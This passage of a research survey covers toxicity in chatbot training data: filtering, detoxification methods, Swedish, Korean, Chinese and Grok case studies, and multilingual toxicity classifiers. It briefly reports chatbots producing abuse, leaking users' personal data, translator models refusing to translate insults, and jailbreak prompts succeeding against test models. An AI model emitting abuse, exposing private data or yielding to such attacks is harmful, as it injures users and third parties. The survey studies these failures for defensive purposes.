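| No filtering | 100 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 million | 15.9 | – |
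| Utterance filtering | 70 | 1.05 billion | 1.05 million | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Author filtering | 30 | 450 million | 450,000 | 11.1 | 6.4 |

Author filtering removed more than twice as much text and worked less well. It dropped every post by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. A user with ten flagged posts out of 100 would stay in the training data, flagged posts included, while a user with three out of 20 would be removed along with 17 harmless posts. The limit was also strict for Reddit. The classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies in the team's test sample, so a typical frequent poster might well exceed the limit.

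After fine-tuning for politeness, the two filtered models were about equally toxic. Xu and colleagues give no figure for an unfiltered small model after the same fine-tuning, but the rates for the full-size BlenderBot (10.0%) and its 90-million-parameter version (9.5%) suggest roughly 10%. On that estimate, filtering lowered the toxicity rate by about three percentage points beyond the reduction from fine-tuning.

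A corpus of 1.5 billion examples is large enough to filter. Neither filtering method made the small models worse at predicting the crowdworkers' conversations, and even author filtering left 450 million examples. Keeping the same share of 1.5 million examples would leave 450,000, about the size of the polite fine-tuning sets. Those sets were enough to make a model that already knew English more polite, but nobody would expect a model to learn a language from them. The share removed would differ in another corpus, depending on how rude its authors are and how often the classifier raises a false alarm.

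### The dispute over toxic pretraining data

Even where text is plentiful, filtering out abuse also leaves a model no chance to learn a good response to it. Roller and colleagues pointed out that chatbots tend to copy from the conversation so far, so an abusive user could still draw abuse from a model trained on clean text. Xu and colleagues gave the same argument as one of their reasons for replacing flagged replies instead of deleting them.

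The hostile test did not directly measure the effect of filtering, because it left out the small models with cleaned training data. It did include DialoGPT, whose developers had removed offensive material from its training data. DialoGPT gave acceptable replies 52.8% of the time, the lowest score of any chatbot without added protection or a deliberately hostile style. But its score rose to 61.7% when the researchers forced it to write longer replies, so the low score is poor evidence against filtering. In the automatic test, utterance filtering did help when chatbots replied to Reddit comments, many of which were offensive. The results do support the view that filtering removes bad examples without supplying good ones.

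There is stronger evidence that crude filters delete the wrong text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large English corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. Its makers dropped every page containing a word from a list that includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions.

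The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because long pages are more likely to contain at least one listed word. Only 31% of the removed pages that the researchers sampled were in groups of mainly sexual content. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The word list removed some kinds of pages far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These dialect labels are rough, especially for long web pages, but the gap is much too large to result from occasional errors. Pages that mention sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36%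 of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and some of these were about same-sex marriage.

Better classifiers seem to do less of this damage. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to newer Common Crawl pages and counted the sentences about real people that each removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Among people from former colonies and some ethnic minorities in the West, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Two smaller classifiers showed a similar gap between women and men. Perspective removed only 0.11–0.13% from every group, and it may have been fairer partly because it removed so little.

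They also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers have become less open about filtering. Several reports, including those on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, do not mention filtering for harmful content, so outsiders cannot check whose text the developers left out.

Another objection is that training can remove toxicity only after a model has learned what it is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding text from 4chan to the training data of a billion-parameter model. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text in steps from 0% to 25%.

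Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a language model, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. For concept i, with a direction vᵢ of length one, the researchers define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

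A feature's entanglement is 0 when its direction inside the model is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it coincides with another one. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap with, say, the one for informal speech, and pushing the model away from abuse would also make it stiff. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations recognised toxic text slightly better when the training data had included 4chan.

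The researchers then tried to correct the models. The table gives the models' toxicity scores on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. The scores were measured with Perspective and range from 0 to 100. Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. The DPO row shows results after preference tuning on a general set of better and worse replies.

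| | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before correction but less toxic after it. The difference after correction was large with DPO and steering, but less than two points with supervised fine-tuning. The benefit levelled off or shrank when 4chan made up more than 10–15% of the training text. Stronger steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.63 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

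Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Training on 4chan data did not by itself protect the model against these attacks. Without steering, they succeeded 82% of the time on the model trained on 4chan data and 80% on the clean model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 38.5% and 46% respectively.

This is a single set of experiments on small English models that continued short texts rather than holding conversations. C4 is also an unusually sanitised baseline, given what its word list removes. The results are good evidence against deleting all abuse from a corpus, but they don't show that a typical forum corpus, which already contains plenty of abuse, should keep all of it.

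The same table offers some support for filtering. Before any correction, the clean model had the lower score, and the gap was wider on a second set of prompts, at 31.15 compared with 46.08. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier findings that cleaned training data reduces unprompted toxicity, even though provocative prompts can still produce toxic replies. Filtering therefore makes most sense for developers who will do little correction afterwards or who publish the pretrained model for others to use, while developers with good preference data need it less.

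### Training against toxic replies

Later methods use toxic conversations as examples of what to avoid. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser gave 1.5 million comments from 4chan's politics board to the 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which gave toxic replies to 14% of them. They then trained the model on a selection of these and other comments, with a reward of +1 for each acceptable reply and −1 for each toxic one.

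A model trained only for this reward might end up repeating one harmless sentence. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the model departs from its original behaviour:

$$R = R_0 - \lambda R_{KL}$$

R₀ is the reward for the reply, R_KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their original values, and λ is the weight of the penalty, here 0.2. Toxic replies fell from 24% to 5%.

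The reward came from three classifiers: Perspective, one for implicit insults, and one that the team built to assess the whole conversation. The last had trouble detecting toxicity in replies that agreed with a toxic statement. A chatbot trained on its output could therefore continue to agree with such statements, as BlenderBot did after fine-tuning for politeness.

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, address a more common situation today, in which a developer takes an existing model and fine-tunes it on conversations that may contain abuse. The abuse may simply come with forum data, or someone may have planted it. Optimus, which the team called TuneShield in an earlier version, combines several of the older ideas in three steps:

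1. A classifier looks for toxic examples in the conversations. The team's own classifier asks a model that already has safety training whether it would be safe to continue the conversation, and treats "no" as a warning.
2. Developers replace each flagged reply with a harmless one and fine-tune the model on the result. This is baked-in safety again, and one of the two options even uses the same bland apology that Xu and colleagues had used. In the other, a language model writes an empathetic reply that suits the conversation.
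3. The model then goes through DPO, with the harmless reply as the preferred one in each pair and the original toxic reply as the rejected one.

The researchers tested this by mixing toxic examples into polite conversations between crowdworkers. In one version, 30% of the examples contained insults, hate or other openly offensive replies. In another, 10% contained subtler failures: agreement with toxic statements, biased opinions, and replies that ignored signs that a user was in danger. They gave the fine-tuned models toxic messages and used a classifier to measure the share of toxic replies. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta with seven billion parameters, using the team's own classifier and the empathetic replies.

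| | Toxic replies, offensive examples (%) | Toxic replies, subtler examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on polite conversations only | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Toxic examples mixed in | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Flagged examples removed | 28.2 | 44.1 |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Flagged replies replaced, then DPO | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Removing the flagged examples was not enough, because the model still learned to be toxic from those the classifier missed. Replacing the replies worked much better. The model was still trained on the missed examples, but also on many toxic messages followed by a good reply. This supports the argument that a chatbot has to learn how to respond to abuse. The team also tested a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot. It gave almost no toxic replies after training on the replaced replies, so they used DPO only for LLaMA-2-Chat.

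DPO helps most when the classifier is poor. When the team used OpenAI's moderation tool instead of its own classifier, replacing the subtler toxic replies left 19.5% of LLaMA-2-Chat's replies toxic, and DPO reduced this to 9.7%. The full method increased training time from 1.22 to 2.49 hours and made the model slightly worse at predicting polite conversation.

Cheruvu and colleagues write that Optimus still works when its classifier misses 85% of one kind of toxicity. Their results support this for biased opinions and ignored danger, where the overall rate of toxic replies stayed close to or below the 13.1% of the model trained on clean conversations, but not for agreement with toxic statements, the largest of the three groups. When the classifier missed 85% of those examples, 46% of the chatbot's replies were toxic, and when it missed 55%, 28.3% were. Optimus depends less on its classifier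 than simple filtering does, but it cannot correct for a kind of toxicity that the classifier rarely detects.

The true rates of toxic replies are probably higher than the table shows, because the classifier used to measure them caught only about 60% of toxic replies in its own tests. The team had set it to avoid false alarms. This affects every row, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the low percentages at the bottom.

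Optimus also addresses only the toxicity that a model picks up during fine-tuning. LLaMA-2-Chat had already been trained to refuse harmful requests before the experiments, but fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse. Cheruvu and colleagues did not try to prevent this, leaving it to future work. A chatbot fine-tuned this way could therefore give very few toxic replies and still help a user break into a neighbour's email account.

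## Chatbots built from Swedish, Korean and Chinese conversations

Developers in the English experiments started with more conversations than they needed. A team working in Swedish may have only one large forum to use, and a company that runs its own chat apps may find its users' private messages more useful than anything on the public web. Chinese developers had billions of conversations but very few labelled examples of abuse to help them clean the text.

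### Two Swedish chatbots

The forum Flashback is known in Sweden as a place to talk anonymously about drugs, prostitution and conspiracy theories, though it also has ordinary threads on computers, economics and sport. Norlund and Stenbom trained their model, Flashback-GPT, on a complete dump of the forum. They knew the text could give the model unwanted biases, but chose to start without any filtering.

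The model learned to imitate the forum's posts, including those by moderators. It tended to reply that a thread was a duplicate and would be locked, so the researchers had to block words such as "mod" during their tests.

A pilot evaluation used 120 threads that the model had not seen, from 12 sections of the forum, and replaced the last post in each with a reply from the model. Three annotators judged whether anything suggested that the last message was not written by a person, and whether it added information. By majority vote, 68% of the model's replies passed as human, compared with 95% of the real posts, and 48% were informative, compared with 83%. All three annotators agreed about humanlikeness for only 48% of the model's replies, so the 68% is a rough figure.

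Neither question concerns toxicity. A sneer at immigrants could easily pass as human on Flashback, and the annotators had no way to record that it was a sneer. They did notice that the model gave short, straight answers and aired opinions less than people did, which leaves less room for abuse. But 41% of the training text came from the sections on society, politics, and culture and media, where hostile arguments are likely to be common. Norlund and Stenbom acknowledged that the forum contains toxic content, called for further scrutiny of the model's biases, and planned to make the model available for that purpose.

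Adewumi, Brännvall and colleagues (2021), in *Småprat*, needed much less Swedish text because they started from DialoGPT, which had already learned to converse from English Reddit threads. They fine-tuned separate copies of the 345-million-parameter version on several Swedish datasets. These came from Familjeliv, a popular forum about pregnancy, parenting and home life; four Swedish forums on Reddit; and a Gothenburg collection of speech transcribed from debates, academic seminars and other occasions. Seven people then rated each chatbot's replies to 30 messages on a four-point scale. The table counts the top two grades as humanlike.

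| Training text | Lines of conversation | Perplexity | Humanlike replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familjeliv | 1,576,360 | 7.1 | 57.3 |
| Gothenburg speech | 108,571 | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| Swedish Reddit | 59,437 | 51.7 | 19.8 |
| Human replies | – | – | 92.1 |

A comparison with Flashback-GPT's 68% would mean little, because the two teams used different messages, questions and rules for counting votes. In *Småprat*, the Reddit chatbot did much worse than the others. Its training data had the fewest lines of conversation, and Adewumi and colleagues suspect that the English conversations in the data also made it harder for the chatbot to learn Swedish.

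Before training, Adewumi and colleagues removed email addresses, links, numbers and some special characters from the Swedish text, but nobody screened it for insults or other abuse. The chatbots' base model, DialoGPT, had been trained on English data that its developers partly cleaned with a blocklist. The team warned that the chatbots might produce stereotypes or offensive language, but did not test for either.

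Some filtering would probably not have made the chatbot much worse. A version trained on 22% as many lines from Familjeliv had a perplexity of 7.4, only slightly worse than the 7.1 for the full set. Both of Xu and colleagues' English filters had kept a larger share than that. However, the two perplexities were measured on different test sets, and nobody rated the replies of the version trained on less data.

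### Lee Luda and private messages

The Korean chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) learned from private chat logs, not public web text. Its developer, Scatter Lab, ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of the dating-advice service submitted excerpts of their conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, in return for advice. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users (more than 15,000 per person) to develop Luda, according to a summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

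Luda was trained on private messages, although Korean has plenty of public web text. The chatbot played a 20-year-old student chatting on Facebook Messenger, and forum threads contain little of the casual, intimate talk that such a character needs. Private messages are full of it, but they also contain remarks that the writers would never have posted in public, and no moderator has reviewed them.

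Scatter Lab trained the algorithms behind the chatbot on the 9.4 billion messages. It also put 100 million of them, written by women in their twenties, into a database. Luda replied to users by selecting a message from this database, whereas BlenderBot and Flashback-GPT composed their own sentences.

A chatbot of this kind may repeat a prejudiced message that a real person once sent to a friend or partner. It may also make a harmless message hateful by using it in the wrong context. For example, if someone had written "ugh, I can't stand them" about noisy neighbours and Luda used that message to answer a question about gay people, the reply would be homophobic. Screening the database one message at a time could catch prejudiced messages but would mostly miss those that become offensive only in a new context.

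Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained that it was vulgar and made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. We can't tell from the complaints how often this happened, because with so many users, even one offensive reply in a thousand would have produced many screenshots.

*Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reported that the chatbot also gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training. Since Luda repeated stored messages, any private details left in the database could reappear in its replies.

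On 11 January, Scatter Lab was considering a temporary suspension of Luda, and the regulator announced that it had begun to establish the facts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*. Luda went offline that month. On 15 January, the company decided to discard the whole database and the conversation model once the official investigations were over, Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The company also offered to delete the messages collected through its apps on request.

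In April 2021, the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that users could not have understood from this that their messages would train a chatbot. It also objected to the company publishing 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with first names and places still in them. The sanctions concerned personal data, not the chatbot's discriminatory replies.

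Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022 with a model that writes its own replies. A generated reply is less likely to repeat a stranger's message word for word, but it can still express a prejudice the model learned from many such messages. The new design therefore did more to protect privacy than it could do on its own to reduce social bias.

Some of the people whose messages Scatter Lab had used sued the company. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, or disguised the users' identities, and that the training counted as scientific research, which would not have required consent. The court rejected both arguments. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*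 that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per affected user and that the company appealed.

The 2021 fine came to about 170 won for each of the 600,000 users. If courts uphold awards hundreds of times larger per user, training chatbots on private messages instead of public conversation will become much riskier, at least where many users sue. Scatter Lab now runs an interactive entertainment service called zeta. In November 2026, it announced a dedicated safety team under Kim Jong-yoon, one of its two chief executives, according to Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026).

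### Chinese chatbots and the shortage of labels

Chinese developers had enough conversation data to discard much of it, but poor tools for deciding what to discard. The chatbot EVA learned from 1.4 billion pairs of a message and a reply, almost as many as the 1.5 billion Reddit comments used for BlenderBot. In *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found no openly available Chinese dataset of offensive language in general, only datasets on narrower subjects such as profanity or sexism. Developers mostly relied on blocklists to remove toxic text.

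Deng and colleagues collected 37,480 comments about race, gender and regional origin from two large Chinese sites, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the social network Weibo, and labelled 48% of them as offensive. They searched for topics and keywords that attract abuse, so that share does not describe Chinese social media as a whole. Three annotators labelled each of the 5,323 comments in the test set. For the much larger training set, a classifier proposed the labels and people checked samples of them.

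The researchers trained a toxicity classifier on this dataset, and it labelled 81% of the test comments correctly. They then gave comments from the dataset to Chinese models as user messages and counted how many replies the classifier flagged. EVA, with 2.8 billion parameters, and CDialGPT, with about 100 million, are dialogue models. CPM is a general language model with 2.6 billion parameters, tested both at full size and in a compressed version. People also judged each model's replies to 100 comments, half of them offensive.

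| | Flagged after harmless comments (%) | Flagged after offensive comments (%) | Flagged overall (%) | Offensive, by human judges (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 3.2 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 11 | 13.4 |
| CDialGPT (large) | 5.4 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 20 | 18.1 |
| CPM (compressed) | 11.9 | 33.9 | 22.8 | 23 | 53.3 |
| CPM | 21.0 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 31 | 45.7 |

All four models gave more offensive replies to offensive comments, as the English chatbots had done. The human judges' figures were close to the classifier's except for CDialGPT, where the judges found noticeably more offence.

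Deng and colleagues suggest two reasons why the dialogue models did better than CPM. The developers of EVA and CDialGPT had strictly cleaned their training data, removing many offensive remarks. CPM also wrote longer replies, which have more room for something offensive.

A rough calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose that any stretch of 13.4 characters, the length of EVA's average reply, has the same 10.8% chance of containing an offensive remark. The chance for a reply as long as CPM's would then be

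$$1 - (1 - 0.108)^{45.7/13.4} \approx 0.32$$

This is almost exactly CPM's actual rate. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the compressed version of CPM wrote even longer replies and was offensive less often. But the replies differed so much in length that the test does not show how much the cleaning helped. A fairer test would have compared replies of similar length, or the same model trained on cleaned and uncleaned text.

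The models also often gave offensive replies to comments that opposed prejudice. In further tests on CPM, Deng and colleagues found that the names of certain groups and negative words made offensive replies more likely. Prompts about feminists or Black men drew more offensive replies than prompts about teenage girls. Prompts containing "not disgust" drew more than those containing "not like", although neither phrase expresses hostility. The model apparently responded more to the words themselves than to the writer's attitude, and someone who objects to discrimination against women has to mention women and discrimination.

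This result needs some caution, because the classifier wrongly flagged 62% of the anti-prejudice comments in its own test set. Typical examples first described a prejudice and then rejected it, and the classifier seems to have flagged them for the first half. If a chatbot agreed with such a comment in similar words, the classifier could have counted the reply as offensive too.

### Social bias in Chinese replies

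A toxicity test also misses stereotypes in polite sentences. Zhou, Deng and colleagues therefore built a second Chinese dataset, CDial-Bias, from 28,343 questions and replies on Zhihu (*Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*, 2022). It covers occupation as well as race, gender and region. In one example, someone asks whether female students generally get better grades than male ones, and the reply claims that all the university staff who do research are men and all those who teach are women. The annotators marked the reply as biased, although it contains no insult.

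The annotators first decided whether each reply made sense without the question, then whether it expressed a prejudice, discussed one, or did neither. If it expressed or discussed one, they named the group concerned and judged the attitude as biased, neutral or opposed to bias. At least three people labelled each reply, and a single vote was enough to mark it as biased.

Annotators marked 7,233 replies as biased and only 454 as opposed to bias, a ratio of 16 to 1. This ratio is inflated because a single vote was enough to mark a reply as biased, while the other labels went to whichever answer received the most votes. The researchers had also searched for contentious topics, which may have raised the share of biased replies. Even so, objections to prejudice are rare in these conversations, so a chatbot trained on similar text would have few to imitate. Baheti and colleagues suggested that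 Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment tend to stay silent, and the same may be true on Zhihu.

Zhou and colleagues gave 262 questions from the dataset to CDialGPT, CPM, EVA and its newer version, EVA2.0. Each model replied to every question ten times, and a classifier labelled the replies. The classifier was mediocre, with an F1 of about 60 out of 100 for biased replies, so the researchers also judged 100 replies per model by hand. The two methods showed similar trends. EVA2.0 gave the largest share of biased replies and CPM the second largest. The researchers published the rates only in a chart.

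EVA and CDialGPT did better partly because they avoided the questions. CDialGPT replied "I don't know" to 13 of the 100 questions in the sample judged by hand. Such a reply counts as irrelevant to bias, so a chatbot can lower its bias score by saying nothing useful. The bland replies from BlenderBot's safety training had a similar advantage in English tests.

The difference between EVA and EVA2.0 is the most informative result because they have the same architecture. EVA2.0's developers had cleaned its training data to make replies relevant, fluent and entertaining. EVA2.0 rarely gave empty replies, but it made more biased statements than any of the other chatbots. Calling training data "cleaned" can therefore be misleading, because a filter that removes dull or irrelevant replies still keeps lively, well-written stereotypes. Removing evasive replies may even make stereotypes more frequent.

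Researchers have since published more Chinese tests. CHBias (2023) measures and reduces bias in conversational models, and CBBQ (2024) is a set of test questions that people and AI wrote together. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), which cites both, again looks at social media language, this time with newer models. Researchers could fill the gap in Chinese by labelling existing conversations, but to repeat the work in Swedish they would first have to find enough conversations to label.

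### Grok in Turkish and Polish

EVA and Flashback-GPT each served one language, but xAI's Grok answers people on X in many. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks in English and abuse in Turkish and Polish. In Turkey, it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and a court in Ankara ordered some of its posts blocked. In Poland, it directed vulgar insults at Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs, said Poland would report the matter to the European Commission.

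xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions that was active for 16 hours and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. This explanation fits the timing. Grok had already been through its training, so training alone can't explain a sudden outbreak of abuse.

The posts Grok was answering also mattered, since the same instructions would have done little harm in a thread about gardening. If a user tagged it in a furious Polish thread about Tusk, the thread became part of the text the model had to continue.

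Grok still had to learn from its training data how to insult people fluently in Turkish and Polish. The public posts from X in that data probably contributed, but ordinary web crawls also contain plenty of insults in both languages. To isolate the effect of the posts, researchers would need to give the same threads and instructions to a similar model that had never trained on X. Without that comparison, the incident is weak evidence about the harm done by training on social media.

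The Grok case is better evidence about instructions. The instructions xAI published were in English, yet Grok became abusive in Turkish and Polish too, so a bad instruction can affect languages other than the one it is written in. There is no count of abusive replies by language, so it is impossible to tell whether Grok's safeguards were weaker in Turkish and Polish than in English.

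## Filtering and measuring harm in languages with few classifiers

Researchers would need a toxicity classifier that works in Turkish or Polish to count how often Grok was abusive in those languages. Developers also need one to clean training text and block bad replies, as Xu and colleagues did in English. Without a good classifier, measurement, cleaning and blocking are all less reliable. The failures are also easy to overlook, because a classifier that misses insults in the training data will miss them in the evaluation too.

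*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Perspective, the Google classifier used in many of the English studies. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. If developers used Perspective at every stage and treated scores of 0.5 or more as toxic, a Hindi forum post containing that word would stay in the training data. If the chatbot then learned the word and used it, the reply filter would let it through, and the final evaluation would count the reply as harmless. A chatbot could therefore get a low toxicity score in Hindi simply because Perspective misses many Hindi insults.

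Classifiers can also overrate toxicity. Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so a German chatbot may score as more toxic than an equally polite French one. Its scores are more reliable for comparing two versions of a chatbot in one language than for comparing languages.

### Making a classifier for a new language

The most direct way to build a classifier for a language is to have its speakers label real comments and then train on them. Deng and colleagues did this for Chinese with more than 37,000 comments, but nobody has done it for most languages. Developers without such labels can machine-translate labelled English comments and train on the result, or translate each new message into English and score it with an English classifier.

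In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this last method, translating text before classifying it, in 17 languages. They paired four translation systems with open classifiers that could score English, and compared the results with those of classifiers that scored the original text. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

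Translating text before classifying it worked better than using the available classifiers in 13 of 16 languages when those classifiers had been trained on a different kind of data from the test, such as tweets by politicians when the test used comments on videos. Developers who download a classifier are usually in this situation. When a classifier had been trained on the same kind of comments as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages, so good native-language labels are still worth collecting.

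The figure of 13 out of 16 somewhat overstates the advantage of translation, because Bell and colleagues compared the best translating combination with the best direct classifier for each language, and there were more translating combinations to choose from. When they used a single multilingual classifier for both approaches, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems. The method will therefore probably help less in Amharic, which has about 280,000 documents in the FineWeb2 collection, than in German, which has 428 million, even though developers working in Amharic need it more. The datasets also differed across languages in their sources and definitions of toxicity, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one language.

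*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can add or hide toxicity, particularly in dialect and in text that mixes languages. A chatbot used as the translator may also refuse to translate an insult, leaving the classifier with nothing useful to score. Bell and colleagues reduced such refusals in every language by fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on translation examples. The fine-tuned model classified better in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text.

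In six of seven low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 was worse at judging toxicity than an English classifier working on translated text. Llama 3.1 is a small model from 2024, so this is weak evidence about the largest current models, but it is relevant to the many developers who use small models because they have to check every message.

### Why translated training data failed in Singapore

Translating the training data is riskier, as Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *LionGuard 2*. They built a classifier for the Singapore government that covers English, Chinese, Malay and, less well, Tamil. Much of its training text is Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows from the other three languages.

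The team collected comments from local forums and labelled them with the three language models whose labels best matched those of six human annotators. It then had GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil to get more data in those languages. The table shows how adding the translations affected the classifier's F1 score (out of 100) on three Tamil tests.

| Training text | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
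|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| Final version (Singlish and English) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |

Adding translated Tamil to the training data made the classifier worse at Tamil on every test. After reading the translations, Tan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini's output often lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. A comment that lost its insult in translation would still be labelled "unsafe", so the classifier would learn to flag harmless Tamil.

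The Singapore result is consistent with the results for translating first. Bell and colleagues translated messages into English, the direction most translation systems handle best, and their English classifiers had been trained on comments that people really wrote. A bad translation affected the score of only one message, whereas in Singapore each bad translation became a training example that affected the scores of many later messages.

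The final version was trained without machine-translated text. It applies a small classifier to OpenAI's multilingual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning in much the same way across languages. Its training data included Chinese and Malay only as words mixed into Singlish, but its F1 on RabakBench was between 78 and 88 in both languages. Local text mattered most, as training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets.

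Translated data can work for simpler tasks. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, trained a model to rewrite rude sentences politely in 15 languages. They had 400 human-written pairs of rude and polite sentences in each of nine languages and only machine-made pairs in the other six. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines politeness, meaning and fluency, the model scored about 0.80 in both German, which had human-written pairs, and French, which did not. It scored 0.45 in Amharic despite the human-written pairs. The contest covered only explicit insults, which probably keep their meaning in translation better than Singlish innuendo does. It also used one multilingual classifier to judge politeness in every language, so Amharic may have scored low partly because the classifier was less accurate in Amharic.

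Several teams now build guard models, language models fine-tuned to judge whether a message or reply is safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including two such projects. SEALGuard was trained on 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages, and it stopped far more harmful prompts in those languages than Meta's Llama Guard. For CultureGuard, language models adapted safety examples to each culture, and native speakers checked the filtered results. The resulting guard model did better outside English than models trained on plain translations.

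### Cleaning pretraining text in 1,811 languages

Developers of open multilingual models face the shortage of classifiers on a much larger scale. The pretraining data described in *Apertus* covers 1,811 languages, but the model's developers built toxicity classifiers for only nine. Some of their other filters don't depend on language. For example, they filtered all their datasets to exclude websites that have opted out of AI training, which only requires checking each site's permissions.

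Counting languages without a classifier overstates the gap, because the text available in many of the smallest is mostly from the Bible and Wikipedia and probably contains little modern abuse. Medium-sized languages with busy forums but no classifier are the most exposed. A model trained on their web pages is also trained on any abuse in them, and the developers cannot tell how much there is. Even so, a poor classifier could do more harm than good if it deleted some groups' text as unevenly as the English word list did.

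### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017, and it became the standard tool largely because it was free, fast and available in 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter training data in 29.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score a new chatbot with Perspective and compare it with the published results.

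Such comparisons were already unreliable, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without telling users. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, an English collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text, a newer version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that developers can compare new classifiers with it.

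No single tool replaces Perspective. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, covers seven languages. Researchers have often used Perspective to test models in 17 languages, and Detoxify lacks 11 of those, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Swedish. OpenAI's moderation tool is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma apply a written policy, so their results depend on its wording. In *Google Perspective API*, staff at the forum software company Discourse recommend general language models instead.

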